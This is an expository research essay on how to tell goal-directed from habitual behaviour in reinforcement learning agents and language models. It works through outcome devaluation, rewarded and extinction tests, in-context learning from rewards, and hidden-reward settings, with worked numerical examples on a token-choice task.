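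If the same rates applied to the token task, the model would quickly learn that an action was good, but it would be as slow as the simple learner in the earlier example to learn that the action had stopped being good. However, the pattern depended on how the experimenters described the task. When the prompt also gave the outcome of the machine the model had not chosen, the model learned more about that machine from bad news than from good. When the prompt attributed a choice to someone else, good and bad news had about equal effects. Schubert and colleagues found similar patterns in small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) that they had trained specifically for these tasks.

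More recent models can also be slow to change. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, tested DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 in games of 100 choices between two options. The fitted learning rates ranged from 0.09 to 0.33. At the least random setting, the models switched after an unrewarded choice at most 10% of the time. Even when both options were equally good, they usually stuck with one. An agent like this might keep choosing A through much of a rewarded test, even though its transcript records every worthless token.

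The fitted rates need some caution because the measure of how consistently the models chose the higher-valued option was at the maximum the analysis allowed. The experimenters also limited each answer to a single token, about the length of a short word, so the models had no room to reason about the transcript before choosing.

Language models can learn much more within an episode when they have room to reason. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026), people and language models had to identify which of four buttons was biased. The biased button showed red 90% of the time and the others 50%. Players pressed buttons for 2 to 15 rounds before answering. Models that reasoned at length gained an estimated 40 percentage points in accuracy between the shortest and longest games, compared with about three points for models restricted to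 a single token.

The improvement came mainly from better use of the evidence. Guiomar and colleagues compared each player with an ideal player to separate mistakes in choosing which buttons to press from mistakes in interpreting the results. Extended reasoning reduced the accuracy lost through poor interpretation by 10.9 points, but reduced the loss from poor button choices by only 3.0 points. The presses earned no reward, so the experiment does not measure relearning directly, but it suggests that a model could learn much more from the same test outcomes when it can reason at length. A learning rate measured with one-word answers may therefore poorly predict how the same model behaves as an agent.

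### Whether language models learn from the rewards

A language model that improves as its transcript grows is not necessarily learning from the rewards in it. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) repeatedly gave models a task along with all their previous answers and a numerical score for each. The answers improved as the record grew, and the researchers concluded that the models were doing reinforcement learning in context.

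Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* They gave a model its previous attempts at programming problems and simulated science tasks, and changed the scores attached to them. In some runs they reversed the scores, so that the worst attempts appeared to be the best. In others they used random scores or none at all. The model improved almost as much as it did with the true scores, whereas the recurrent networks fell to chance without the reward input.

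Kwon and colleagues also compared six models on fixed sets of previous attempts. Of the 360 combinations of model and problem, only 14 showed an improvement that depended on correct scores. In another 133, previous attempts helped, but incorrect scores worked at least as well. The remaining 213 showed no improvement.

Seeing an attempt made a model more likely to repeat it, even when the attempt was bad. One model reproduced the worst attempt in a set 0.7% of the time with no record, 3.1% when the record included that attempt without a score, and 2.5% when the record gave its true, low score. Scores shifted behaviour in the expected direction, but their largest effect was about 14% of the effect of showing the attempt. Telling the model to try something different had almost no effect.

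Imitation of this kind could complicate a devaluation test. By the end of training on the token task, the transcript contains many choices of A, and a language model might continue to choose A for that reason alone, whether or not it has learned that red tokens are now worthless. This would look like a habit, but a habit depends on the action having earned rewards, whereas this repetition might occur even if A had never earned anything.

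Imitation does not explain all in-context learning, though. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2024), Llama 3 70B played a simple game in which it had to find the most rewarding sequence of two choices. A rule that repeated frequent past actions predicted its choices worse than chance, while a rule that learned from rewards predicted them much better. In a separate task, the model predicted another agent's moves in a grid. It predicted the same moves more accurately when the transcript showed the true rewards than random ones.

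The difference between the tasks may explain the conflict. A model can judge much of a program's quality from its general knowledge of programming, so it may not need the score much. In a game with arbitrary actions, it can learn which action is better only from the rewards. The token task is more like the game, so the results of Kwon and colleagues are at most weak evidence that rewards would have little effect there. Kwon and colleagues also did not test models with more than 100 billion parameters or models trained specifically to learn from rewards in context.

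### Which learning rule the agent has acquired

An agent's training algorithm does not determine how the agent learns within an episode. Wang and colleagues trained their networks with a model-free algorithm, yet one network's choices looked model-based on the two-step task, a common test for distinguishing model-free from model-based control. They nevertheless suspected that this network was using a model-free method with a helpful way of representing the situation. They expected that networks trained on varied but structured tasks would often fall between the two categories.

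Demircan and colleagues looked inside Llama and found a pattern of activity that rose and fell with the prediction errors of a model-free learner. When they switched this pattern off, the model performed worse and its choices looked less like those of that learner. Switching off a pattern unrelated to prediction errors did not make its choices less like the learner's. This is good evidence that Llama used something like a prediction error, but the comparison of behaviour did not include a model-based rule. In another experiment, Llama was given a long sequence of moves between places, without any rewards, and its activity came to resemble a successor representation, which predicts the situations likely to follow the present one. An agent that tracks prediction errors may therefore also represent where its actions lead.

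Good performance does not show which rule an agent has learned either. Thompson sampling, one of the algorithms that the recurrent networks outperformed, forms a range of beliefs about how good each option is, picks one at random in proportion to its probability, and acts on it. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested whether transformers trained to learn in context do the same, as theory predicts under ideal conditions. If they did, rearranging past outcomes should not affect their choices in a task whose odds never change, because the totals would be the same. Their current choice probabilities should also equal the average of their choice probabilities after further outcomes they predict. The transformers failed both tests, even when they performed almost exactly as well as Thompson sampling.

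The rule may also be neither model-free nor model-based in the usual sense. In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) trained a small transformer to find rewards in grids and branching mazes by showing it the correct actions instead of rewarding it. In a new grid, the transformer performed almost perfectly after encountering the reward once, and it often found shortcuts that did not appear in its record of the maze.

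Fang and Rajan looked for signs of the two standard methods, model-free learning and planning. A model-free learner should store values that guide it towards the reward, but in the branching mazes they could read such values reliably only within two or three steps of the reward. A planner should use its memories of the places along the route when it chooses, but the model still chose correctly when the researchers blocked access to those memories. In the grids, the model seemed to work out its position and the direction of the goal. In the mazes, it seemed to mark the important parts of the route while reading its record, then look up those marks when it chose.

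An agent using that strategy relies on knowledge of where actions lead, but does much of the computation before it has to choose. If a similar agent learned the token task, it might mark action A as useful while red tokens still had value. Its response to devaluation would then depend on whether it updated that mark when it learned that red tokens had lost their value, or checked their current value before using the mark.

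## How feedback during a test can imitate goal-directed choice

In a rewarded test, a fast learner can find out that action A no longer pays by performing it. If one or two worthless red tokens are enough to teach it this, it will choose A rarely over the whole session, much as a goal-directed agent would. The argument that such a result does not show goal-directed choice has four steps:

1. Devaluation reveals goal-directed choice only when the agent uses what it knew before the test, namely that A brings red tokens and that red tokens are now worthless.
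2. A rewarded test gives the agent new evidence about what its actions pay.
3. A fast model-free learner changes its choices in response to this evidence, without knowing what A brings.
4. A low rate of choosing A over a session therefore does not show that the agent's choices were goal-directed.

A goal-directed agent would also choose A rarely, so the low rate does not show whether the agent is goal-directed or habitual.

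### The token task with feedback

Suppose a model-free agent finishes training with both stored values at 1. Red tokens then become worthless, and the agent enters a rewarded test in which A gives a reward of 0 and B still gives 1. After each choice of A, the agent uses the same update rule as before, moving *Q*(A) a fraction *η* of the way towards the reward.

The agent also needs a way to turn stored values into choices. A common rule, softmax, gives the chance of choosing A as

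*P*(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(5 × (*Q*(B) − *Q*(A))))

where exp is the exponential function. The number 5 is the inverse temperature, which sets how consistently the agent chooses the action with the higher value. When the two values are equal, the agent chooses A half the time. When *Q*(B) is higher by 1, it chooses A 0.7% of the time.

With *η* at 0.5, one worthless token lowers *Q*(A) to 0.5, and the chance of choosing A falls from 50% to 7.6%. A second token lowers that chance to 2.3%. Choosing B leaves *Q*(B) unchanged because its reward matches what the agent expects. These settings are realistic for people. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* uses the same two values in some of its simulations because they match the medians from an earlier experiment with human players.

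At a much smaller *η* of 0.00005, the rate Wang and colleagues used to adjust one network's weights, the agent would need about 13,863 worthless tokens to halve *Q*(A). This number illustrates only the difference in scale, because a network's weights do not behave like a single stored value.

A goal-directed agent already knows that A brings red tokens and that they are worthless, so it values A at 0 before its first choice. The table compares the three agents over a session of 20 choices, with the same choice rule for each.

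| Agent | Chance that the first choice is A | Chance of A after one worthless token | Average choices of A out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insensitive (*η* = 0.00005) | 50% | 50% | 10.0 |
| Relearning (*η* = 0.5) | 50% | 7.6% | 1.9 |
| Goal-directed | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.1 |

Over the whole session, the relearning agent behaves much more like the goal-directed agent than the insensitive one. In about 84% of sessions, it chooses A only once or twice. But on the first choice it behaves exactly like the insensitive agent, because nothing has changed its stored values yet.

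An experimenter would need to know how noisy the agent's choices are to tell the two agents apart by their average totals of 1.9 and 0.1. A goal-directed agent with an inverse temperature of 2.2 would choose A about 10% of the time, or about twice in 20 choices, which is close to the relearning agent's average of 1.9. Their first choices would still differ, because the goal-directed agent would have about a 10% chance of choosing A and the relearning agent a 50% chance.

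Slower learners can also produce misleading totals. With *η* at 0.1, the agent would choose A about 5 times out of 20 and B about 15 times. An experimenter would see a clear preference for B, even though the agent had acquired all of it during the test.

The size of the devaluation also affects how fast the agent relearns. In one experiment, *The evaluation of devaluation* made an outcome cost people money, partly so that every participant would find it unpleasant. This makes the devaluation more reliable, but it would also let an agent learn more from each outcome in a rewarded test. If each red token took one point from the relearning agent, a single token would lower *Q*(A) from 1 to 0, and the chance of choosing A would drop to 0.7%.

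### Knowledge from before the test

The first step of the argument depends partly on how "goal-directed" is defined. If the term covered any agent whose behaviour comes to serve its current interests, however it gets there, it would include the relearning agent, which keeps one number for each action and has no record of tokens. The term would then no longer separate the two kinds of agent that devaluation experiments set out to distinguish. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, call outcome devaluation the traditional "gold-standard test" for whether an agent can predict the specific outcomes of its actions, but an agent can pass a rewarded test without predicting any of them.

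Machine learning researchers have reached a similar view with their own test. *The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) introduces a version with two exits at opposite ends of an environment. An agent first learns that one exit gives 4 points and the other 2. The reward at the better exit then drops to 1 point, and the agent practises only in a small area around that exit, behind a one-way passage. It can discover the new reward there but gets no new experience of the rest of the environment. Finally, the experimenters return the agent to the middle and see which exit it heads for.

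An agent that plans with a model of the environment should now go to the exit with a reward of 2. Van Seijen and colleagues used a score called regret to measure how far each method fell short of this. At regular intervals during further training, they multiplied the share of runs that failed to reach the better exit by the number of training steps since the last check, then added up the results. The planning method scored 0. Two model-free methods, Sarsa and Q-learning, scored about 14,900 and 39,500 because they had to learn the new route from further experience.

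The difference was much harder to see when the agents learned the second task from scratch, with feedback from the whole environment. A planning method that also had to cope with irrelevant information scored about 33,000, while Sarsa, which did not have to, scored about 30,100. After practice near the changed exit, the same planning method again scored 0. We therefore could not tell which method could plan from how fast it learned with full feedback.

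*Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) reports the same result with a revised test. It compares Sarsa with three methods that learn a model of the environment. All three learned the first task about equally fast, but only one changed its route after practising near the changed exit. Another failed because it recalculated values only for the places it was visiting. The third failed because its predictions about the next two steps assumed it would keep following its old route.

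Once the agents could explore the whole environment again, all of these methods learned the best route. Wan and colleagues describe such adaptation as standard for most reinforcement learning methods, whether or not they use a model. A rewarded test of devaluation gives agents similar new experience and can hide the same differences between methods.

The comparison is not exact because, during the local practice, the agents walk the last few steps to the changed exit and learn directly that those steps are worth less. Only their choices further from the exit depend on combining the new reward with what they already knew.

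### What counts as new evidence

In a rewarded test, the outcome of one action can also be evidence about other actions. In 2016, Wang and colleagues trained networks on pairs of slot machines whose chances of paying always added up to 1, so a reward from one machine was evidence that the other was worse. In their 2018 paper, a network trained this way found the better machine faster than a network trained on independent machines.

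An agent with a similar history could avoid A without ever receiving a worthless red token. Suppose that in most of its earlier tasks, one action was rewarded and the other was not. If the agent happens to choose B first in the rewarded test and receives a valuable blue token, it may infer that A is the unrewarded action. An experimenter who counted only the choices made before the first red token would mistake this inference for knowledge the agent had before the test. The first choice avoids this problem because the agent makes it before seeing the result of any action.

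An agent that already knows red tokens are worthless learns nothing new from receiving one and has no reason to change its behaviour, whereas the model-free agent has no other sign that anything has happened.

### Whether a fast learner changes its choices

There is evidence that step 3 does happen. In Turner and Balleine's rewarded test, the rats with an aversion pressed like the control rats until pellets arrived, and less afterwards.

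Some agents that could learn from feedback don't. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) examined Centaur, a language model trained on people's choices in psychology experiments. Centaur chose repeatedly between two options, and after 50 choices the option that had given more reward no longer did. On average, Centaur shifted only slightly away from that option, though the runs varied widely. In some runs, it chose that option every time after the first few trials, even though its training data had included a task with several such reversals.

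An agent that behaved like this would keep choosing A throughout a rewarded test, so its results could not be mistaken for goal-directed choice. Step 3 therefore applies only to agents that learn quickly from the outcomes in the test, and a researcher has to check whether each agent does.

### Inference from a single outcome

An agent may also learn more from a worthless token than the model-free rule allows. If it knows that A brings red tokens, it may infer from a single worthless one that all red tokens have lost their value. It would then avoid A because of what A brings, so describing its change of preference only as relearning would be incomplete, even though it learned about the loss of value during the test.

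In one of their 2018 simulations, Wang and colleagues showed that a recurrent meta-learner can make inferences of this general kind. The simulation copied an experiment in which monkeys earned juice by looking at targets. On each trial a target appeared on the left or the right, and the network had to respond towards it. Only one side earned a reward at a time, and the rewarded side sometimes switched without warning.

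When the network responded to one target and the result revealed that the rewarded side had switched, the value it assigned to the other target changed too. The change showed in the prediction error when the other target next appeared, before the network had received any new result from it. The monkeys' dopamine neurons, which signal such errors, had shown a similar but smaller effect. The network's activity at the start of each trial also reflected which side was currently rewarded, and this pattern flipped abruptly after a trial that revealed a switch.

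The simple update rule, which revises one action at a time, could not produce this result. So feedback can prompt inference, and a quick change of behaviour in a rewarded test does not necessarily mean that the agent is adjusting stored values one at a time.

The simulation still differs considerably from a devaluation test. Only one target appeared at a time, and its position determined the correct response, so the network never had to choose between targets. Both targets also earned the same kind of reward, so the network's responses could not have depended on which kind each target earned. The network had also been trained on this same switch for 100,000 episodes of five trials each, which gave it many chances to learn that when one side stops being rewarded, the other side starts.

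Language models can also adjust after one error. In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026), people and language models learned the correct responses to a set of stimuli, and then the context changed without warning so that those responses were wrong. Accuracy fell to nearly 0% on the first trial after the change, but in many sessions it recovered on the next trial, including for stimuli that had not yet appeared in the new context. The paper concludes that a single error had triggered an update to the whole task at once.

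Part of this sudden recovery comes from how the paper sorted the sessions. It classed a session as showing inference when accuracy on the trial after the first error was better than chance, so those sessions were bound to show a quick recovery. The result still shows that such sessions occur in both people and language models, and that responses to untested stimuli can change without new experience of them.

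### Carry-over to an untried action

Two extra actions would help separate relearning from inference in the token task. Suppose the agent also learns that action C earns red tokens and action D earns blue ones. In the test, it performs A once and receives a worthless red token. The experimenter then offers only C and D.

The relearning agent has lowered *Q*(A), but its stored values for C and D are both still 1, so it chooses C half the time. If an agent has instead inferred that red tokens are worthless, it values C at 0 and chooses it 0.7% of the time. Both agents would avoid A at this point, so we can tell them apart by their choices between C and D but not by further choices between A and B.

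Some experiments with people already use this logic. In one variant of the two-step task, a trial can begin from either of two starting points, and both lead to the same two places. Suppose a player finds a reward in one of those places, then begins the next trial from the other starting point. A player who knows that both starting points lead to the same places should be just as likely to return to the rewarded one as if the starting point had not changed. In *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, people returned about equally often in both cases.

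*When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* simulated 1,000 agents on the task and found that even purely model-free ones showed a little carry-over of this sort. If one place gives high rewards for a long time, a model-free agent gradually learns to head there from both starting points. After a reward there, it will then tend to return from either starting point, although that reward taught it nothing about the one it had not just used. In the token task, testing C immediately after a single red token avoids this problem, because the agent has had no time to learn about C separately.

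Carry-over also doesn't show when the agent uses the fact that A and C bring the same thing. *Distinct replay signatures* points out that an agent could look ahead at the moment of choice, or it could update the value of the other starting point just after the feedback. In the token task, an agent using the second method would lower its value for C as soon as it received the worthless token. Both methods use the link between A and C, but only the first is model-based choice in the usual sense.

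### Learned rules about reversals

An agent might also stop choosing C because it has learned that A and C tend to stop producing reward at the same time. It would not need to know anything about red tokens.

Monkeys seem to use a rule of this kind when a task is familiar. In *Distinct roles of monkey OFC-subcortical pathways in adaptive behavior* (Oyama, Majima and colleagues, 2024), two monkeys chose between pairs drawn from five pictures worth one to five drops of juice. During a session the order of values reversed, so that the best picture became the worst. The monkeys took 30 to 50 trials to adjust when the pictures were new, but only three to five when they had seen the same five pictures for months. With the familiar pictures, they chose well even among those whose new values they had not yet experienced.

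Oyama and colleagues compared two models of these choices. One learned each picture's value separately, using only that picture's rewards, and it better explained choices between new pictures. The other held two complete sets of values in memory and switched between them when rewards were surprising, and it better explained choices between familiar pictures. Temporarily silencing one pathway in the monkeys' brains slowed their adjustment only with new pictures, while silencing a different pathway slowed it only with familiar ones. The two ways of adjusting therefore seem to depend partly on different circuits.

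A monkey that switches between two remembered sets of values has made an inference, but it may not have worked out the value of any picture from the outcome that picture leads to. The results from people and language models on sudden changes of context, and those from the inferred-value simulation, can be interpreted the same way.

Simulations by Akam and colleagues show that an agent needs little to follow such a rule. They used a simplified two-step task in which the first action usually led to one of two places. One place gave a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities swapped occasionally. One of their agents used the last result as a cue. For example, after a reward in the first place, it chose the action that usually led there. It had acquired these responses through model-free learning, and they stayed the same whichever place was currently better.

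This agent's choices looked model-based in the standard analysis, which compares each trial with the one before, but Akam and colleagues describe its strategy as essentially a fixed habit. Because only the most recent result affected its choices, an analysis that looked several trials back could distinguish it from a planner. Another agent estimated which place was currently better and made a fixed choice for each possibility. Its behaviour closely resembled a planner's even in the longer analysis, and the two could be distinguished only by fitting detailed models to the choices.

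In the token task, an experimenter can make such rules less useful by changing which actions share a colour from episode to episode. If A and C earn red tokens in one episode and A and D in the next, an agent cannot rely on A and C failing together. To know which other action to avoid after one worthless token, it has to remember which colour each action has earned in the current episode.

Even then, the result would be good evidence only that the agent knows C brings red tokens. A devaluation test is also meant to show that the agent knew before the test that red tokens had lost their value. This result would not show that, because the agent received a worthless red token during the test. An agent that had forgotten the devaluation could still pass, like the rats with damage to the insular cortex. The first choice between A and B is a harder test because it depends on both facts.

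### When adapting quickly is enough

Some people may accept all four steps and still doubt that they matter. They want an agent to stop doing something useless, and they consider one that stops after a single bad result flexible enough. The token task gives this view some support. Over 20 choices, the relearning agent wastes 1.9 on average, compared with 0.1 for the goal-directed agent and 10 for the insensitive one. The relearning agent therefore gains about four fifths of the benefit of being goal-directed, and it would gain a larger share in a longer session.

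An agent in ordinary use also tends to see the results of its actions, so a rewarded test resembles ordinary use more closely than an extinction test, in which every action suddenly stops producing anything. Someone who wants to predict how an agent will perform could reasonably prefer the rewarded test.

Planning does not always bring more reward either. Akam and colleagues found that in the original two-step task, a model-based agent earned a reward on 55.7% of trials and a simple model-free agent on 55.8%. In the simplified version, the model-based agent did better, with 64.9% against 59.4%, but an agent that tracked which place was better and responded by a fixed rule did about as well. When feedback is frequent and mistakes lose little reward, a good learned rule can earn as much as knowledge of outcomes.

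If someone wrongly tells a goal-directed agent that red tokens are worthless, its reliance on earlier knowledge becomes a disadvantage. It will choose A only 0.7% of the time and may take a long time to discover the error. The relearning agent would probably try A within its first few choices and find that A is still rewarded.

These points make a good case for quick adaptation when trying the action once does little harm. They fail when the first mistake is very harmful or can't be undone. Suppose performing A now loses 100 points instead of earning nothing. The goal-directed agent takes this into account and has almost no chance of choosing A. The relearning agent still has a 50% chance of choosing A on its first choice, because its stored value reflects only what A used to earn. If an action deletes the only copy of a file, learning from the result won't bring the file back.

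Delayed feedback causes a similar problem. If the results of the first ten choices arrive only after the tenth, the relearning agent will choose A about five times before it can learn anything, compared with about 1.5 times in those ten choices if results were immediate. The delay does not affect the goal-directed agent, which can identify A as a poor choice without the results.

Without feedback, the relearning agent never improves. It chooses A about 10 times out of 20, just like the insensitive agent. Agents can lack feedback whenever their actions affect someone else or have effects that appear somewhere they do not look.

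Relearning is also inefficient when many actions lead to the same outcome. If 30 actions earned red tokens and the tokens became worthless, the relearning agent would have to try each action before it stopped valuing them all. An agent that knew which actions earned red tokens could stop choosing all 30 as soon as it learned that the tokens were worthless. The exit experiments show this on a larger scale, since a change at one exit altered the best route from almost everywhere.

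So whether an agent is flexible enough depends on where it will work. A rewarded test fairly assesses an agent for settings where results are quick, visible and easy to obtain. It would overestimate the same agent in other settings, which are often where people would most want to know whether an agent acts for the sake of an outcome.

### What a rewarded test measures

A rewarded test measures how quickly and how completely an agent's choices adapt when it can see their results. This depends on the agent's knowledge from before the test, relearning, inference, learned rules and the noise in its choices. A record of each choice is more useful than a session total, which combines these effects, because the record shows whether the agent avoided A from the start or only after a red token arrived.

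Researchers disagree about how much they can infer about an agent's internal workings from how quickly it adapts. Van Seijen and colleagues intended their regret score to measure how close an agent comes to ideal model-based behaviour. Two years later Wan and colleagues, including two of the same researchers, gave up this graded use of the score. They argued that an agent can also relearn faster because it explores better or represents its surroundings better, neither of which requires a model. Their revised test measures only whether the agent reaches nearly the best performance before it gets fresh experience of the whole environment.

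Likewise, after devaluation, two agents may relearn at different speeds in a rewarded test, but relearning faster does not make an agent more goal-directed. The speed is worth reporting as a measure of adaptation, together with how often each agent received outcomes and how bad they were.

Persistence in a rewarded test is more informative than a decline. If an agent keeps choosing A as often as B while it receives worthless red tokens, it has neither used earlier knowledge of their value nor learned from receiving them. Forgetting the devaluation can explain persistence in an extinction test, but cannot easily explain it in a rewarded test, because each red token is a reminder. The experimenter must still make sure that red tokens are worthless to the agent and that it is not simply copying its earlier choices.

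Feedback during a rewarded test can influence every choice except the first. A single first choice is weak evidence of goal-directed behaviour, because the relearning agent avoids A half the time by chance. Over ten independent first choices, the relearning agent would avoid A every time in only about 0.1% of cases, compared with about 93% for the goal-directed agent.

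## What a missing reward tells a fast learner

An extinction test prevents relearning by delivering no tokens. But an agent that expects a token and gets nothing can infer that the tokens have stopped, and a fast learner may do this after one or two choices. This inference gives a habitual agent no reason to prefer B, but it can remove a goal-directed agent's reason to prefer B and make that agent look habitual.

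### How quickly an agent can tell that payment has stopped

Suppose an agent begins the test believing there is a 5% chance that actions no longer pay. If they do still pay, each action earns a token with probability *p*, as it did in training. An unpaid action is certain if payment has stopped and has probability 1 − *p* if it has not. After *n* unpaid actions in a row, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

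*P*(stopped) = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × (1 − *p*)ⁿ)

If actions were rewarded 90% of the time in training, two unrewarded actions raise the probability that rewards have stopped to 84%. If actions were rewarded half the time, it takes five unrewarded actions to make this more likely than not, and if they were rewarded 10% of the time, it takes 28. In the token task every action was rewarded, so *p* is 1 and a single missing token is conclusive.

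The starting belief matters too. An agent that initially gave a stop a 0.1% chance would need 3, 10 and 66 unrewarded actions instead of 2, 5 and 28. A recurrent meta-learner would get its starting belief from its training tasks, so it should notice a stop sooner if rewards often stopped in those tasks. A trained network may not follow Bayes' rule exactly, but the calculation shows how much an efficient learner could infer from the same evidence.

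Animals show a similar pattern, the partial reinforcement extinction effect, in which they persist longer without reward if reward was only occasional during training. *Affective–associative two-process theory* describes an explanation based on the number of expected rewards that fail to arrive. The Bayesian agent fits this explanation fairly well. By the time its probability that reward has stopped passes one half, it has missed about 1.8 expected rewards at the 90% rate, 2.5 at the 50% rate and 2.8 at the 10% rate.

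Gallistel (2025), in *Reconceptualized Associative Learning*, reports that extinction takes ten times as many unrewarded trials when only one training trial in ten brings a reward as when every trial does. Gallistel argues that this counts against learning rules like the one for *Q*(A). Under that rule, an action that earned one point 10% of the time would end training with a stored value near 0.1, and that value should need fewer unrewarded actions to fall to any given low level. Gallistel suggests instead that the brain records when events happened and searches that record for the point when the rate of reward changed. In simulations, this method reproduced the persistence of pigeons trained at different rates.

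An agent trained on dense reward, where most actions are rewarded, can therefore recognise an extinction test almost immediately. With sparse reward, the test changes the agent's beliefs less. At the 10% reward rate, an agent that had made 20 unrewarded choices would still see only a 30% chance that reward had stopped.

But sparse reward also weakens the initial preference. If B earns one point 10% of the time, it is worth 0.1 points per choice on average, and under the choice rule used earlier a goal-directed agent would initially choose the worthless A 38% of the time instead of 0.7%. Making each token worth ten points would restore the original preference. A and B also need to have been rewarded equally often. If A had been rewarded 90% of the time and B 10%, an agent that tracked each action separately would give up on A first, even without a devaluation.

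### How extinction hides goal-directed choice

The goal-directed agent in the token task values A at 0. It values B at the worth of a blue token times its estimate of the chance that B still brings one. This estimate starts at 1. Suppose that each unrewarded choice of B halves it, as it would with *η* at 0.5, and that the inverse temperature is still 5.

| Unpaid choices of B so far | Value of B | Chance of choosing A |
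|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.7% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 7.6% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 22% |
| 3 | 0.125 | 35% |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 42% |

The agent still knows which token each action used to bring and what that token is worth. It chooses A more often because B now seems almost as useless. Over 20 choices, it would choose A about 8.2 times on average, compared with 10 times for a habitual agent. In a rewarded test, the same goal-directed agent would choose A only 0.1 times. An average over a long extinction test therefore greatly understates how sensitive the agent was at the start. A shorter test understates it less, because the agent would choose A about once in its first five choices, compared with 2.5 times for the habitual agent.

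A faster learner would lose its preference even sooner. If the agent treated the first missing token as proof that neither action produced tokens, it would choose at random from the second choice onwards. It would choose A about 9.5 times out of 20, and an experimenter who looked only at that total could hardly distinguish it from a habitual agent.

These agents have to choose A or B, but an agent that can also do nothing may stop responding, which leaves no preference to measure. *Food Restriction Level and Reinforcement Schedule Differentially Influence Behavior* excluded mice with unlimited food from its devaluation analysis because they pressed too rarely for a decrease to show. Turner and Balleine checked for this problem in their second experiment and found that the rats pressed even less between signals than during the unreliable signal, so pressing during that signal could still have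 fallen.

Among the hungry mice, extinction had a larger effect than devaluation. One group of 14 pressed 6.5 times a minute after eating chow and 6.7 times after eating the sugar solution they had worked for. But they pressed 9.0 times a minute in their first test and 4.3 times in their second, whichever food came first. On the devaluation index, where 0.5 means no effect, those that had the chow test first averaged 0.66 and those that had the sugar test first averaged 0.32. An experimenter who gave every mouse the chow test first would have mistaken extinction for goal-directed behaviour.

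### When a worthless token and no token look the same

Some artificial agents learn about outcomes only through a single number, the reward. Such an agent receives 0 whether action A brings a worthless red token or nothing, so A gives it the same input in a rewarded test as in an extinction test.

During training, both actions give a reward of 1, so the agent cannot learn that A's token is red and B's is blue. The experimenter also cannot devalue only the red tokens, because the agent would receive a worthless red token as a 0 with no colour attached. Even an excellent planner could not pass an extinction test with this reward signal, so failing one would not show that the agent was habitual.

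The agent must therefore be able to observe an outcome's identity separately from its value. For example, it could see the token's colour in one input and receive its reward in another. A worthless red token would then appear as "red, 0" and a missing token as "nothing, 0". The agent could also learn that red tokens had lost their value by seeing them without performing A.

A zero can also mean either that the reward was zero or that the agent did not see the reward. Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024), in *Beyond Optimism*, study agents in a framework that separates these cases. The environment always produces a reward, but a separate process, the monitor, determines whether the agent sees it. An unseen reward is marked with a symbol that is not a number. The paper distinguishes unseen rewards from sparse reward, where the agent sees every reward but most are zero.

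An agent that confuses an unseen reward with a reward of zero can learn the wrong behaviour. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2026) describes a simulated robot that earned a point for watering a dry plant and lost one for watering a wet plant, but could not always see these rewards. Agents that treated unseen rewards as zero, or ignored those experiences, could settle on poorer behaviour. An agent that learned to predict unseen rewards from the ones it had seen did nearly as well as possible in some versions of the task, but it could predict wrongly in situations unlike those where it had seen rewards.

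If the experimenter in a hidden-outcome test hides each token by entering a reward of 0, the agent receives the same input as in extinction, even though the tokens still count in the experimenter's records.

### Four things called "no reward"

Researchers may describe several different procedures as giving an agent no reward. These procedures give the agent different information, and some may be unlike anything in its training.

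| Procedure | What the agent can learn from it | Familiar from training? |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver a reward of 0 | The action did not pay, and payment may have stopped | Yes, if some actions earned nothing |
| Remove the reward input | Nothing directly about payment, unless the agent takes the gap for a zero | Usually not |
| Hide the outcome but say that it counts | Nothing about payment, if the agent understands and believes the statement | Usually not |
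| End the episode after the choice | Nothing that can affect a later test choice, if no memory carries over | Yes, if training episodes ended this way |

An experimenter who removes the reward input from a neural network still has to put a number in its place. If that number is 0, the network cannot distinguish a removed reward from a reward of zero. A second input indicating whether the reward is visible would remove the ambiguity, but only if the network had learned during training what that input meant.

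With a language model, the experimenter can leave the reward out of the transcript. The model may detect the missing line, but the evidence on how much this matters is mixed. Song and colleagues asked a model to keep giving answers different from its earlier ones without showing it any scores, and its best answers were significantly worse than when it had scores. Kwon and colleagues, by contrast, found that removing scores hardly changed how much models improved. Both experiments measured improvement at a task, so neither shows whether a model would treat a missing reward as a sign that rewards had stopped.

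People are used to outcomes that still count when hidden, but most reinforcement learning agents are not, because they normally see every reward during training. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) give the example of a human supervisor who provides an agent's rewards and then leaves. The agent no longer sees any rewards, but its task is the same, because the supervisor would still give the same rewards if present.

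How an agent behaves when it can't see rewards depends on what it assumes about them. The agent designed by Kazemipour and colleagues eventually assumes the worst about outcomes it has never been able to observe. In their example, one path leads to gold, another to a snake, and a third to either a snake or a treasure worth more than the gold. The agent can never see what the third path brings, so it avoids that path even if the treasure is there. In the token task, an agent like this would have no reason to avoid either action, because it would have seen both kinds of token in training. But it might avoid a new action whose outcome was hidden from the start, and an experimenter could mistake this for a response to devaluation.

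Optimism causes a different problem. Parisi and colleagues describe an agent in a corridor with a small coin nearby and a large coin further away. It can see what a coin is worth only after pressing a button, which carries a penalty. An optimistic agent assumes both coins are very valuable, skips the button and keeps collecting the nearer coin, so it never sees a reward that would correct its estimate. An agent that persists with a poor choice during a hidden-outcome test may therefore be acting on false beliefs about the outcomes rather than out of habit.

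Ending the episode after one choice avoids these problems for that choice, because nothing that happens afterwards can influence it. Some tasks already work this way, such as the programming problems that Kwon and colleagues used. The model wrote one complete program, which ended the episode, and was scored on the share of tests the program passed. The scores went into the record the model read in later episodes, so it could still learn across episodes.

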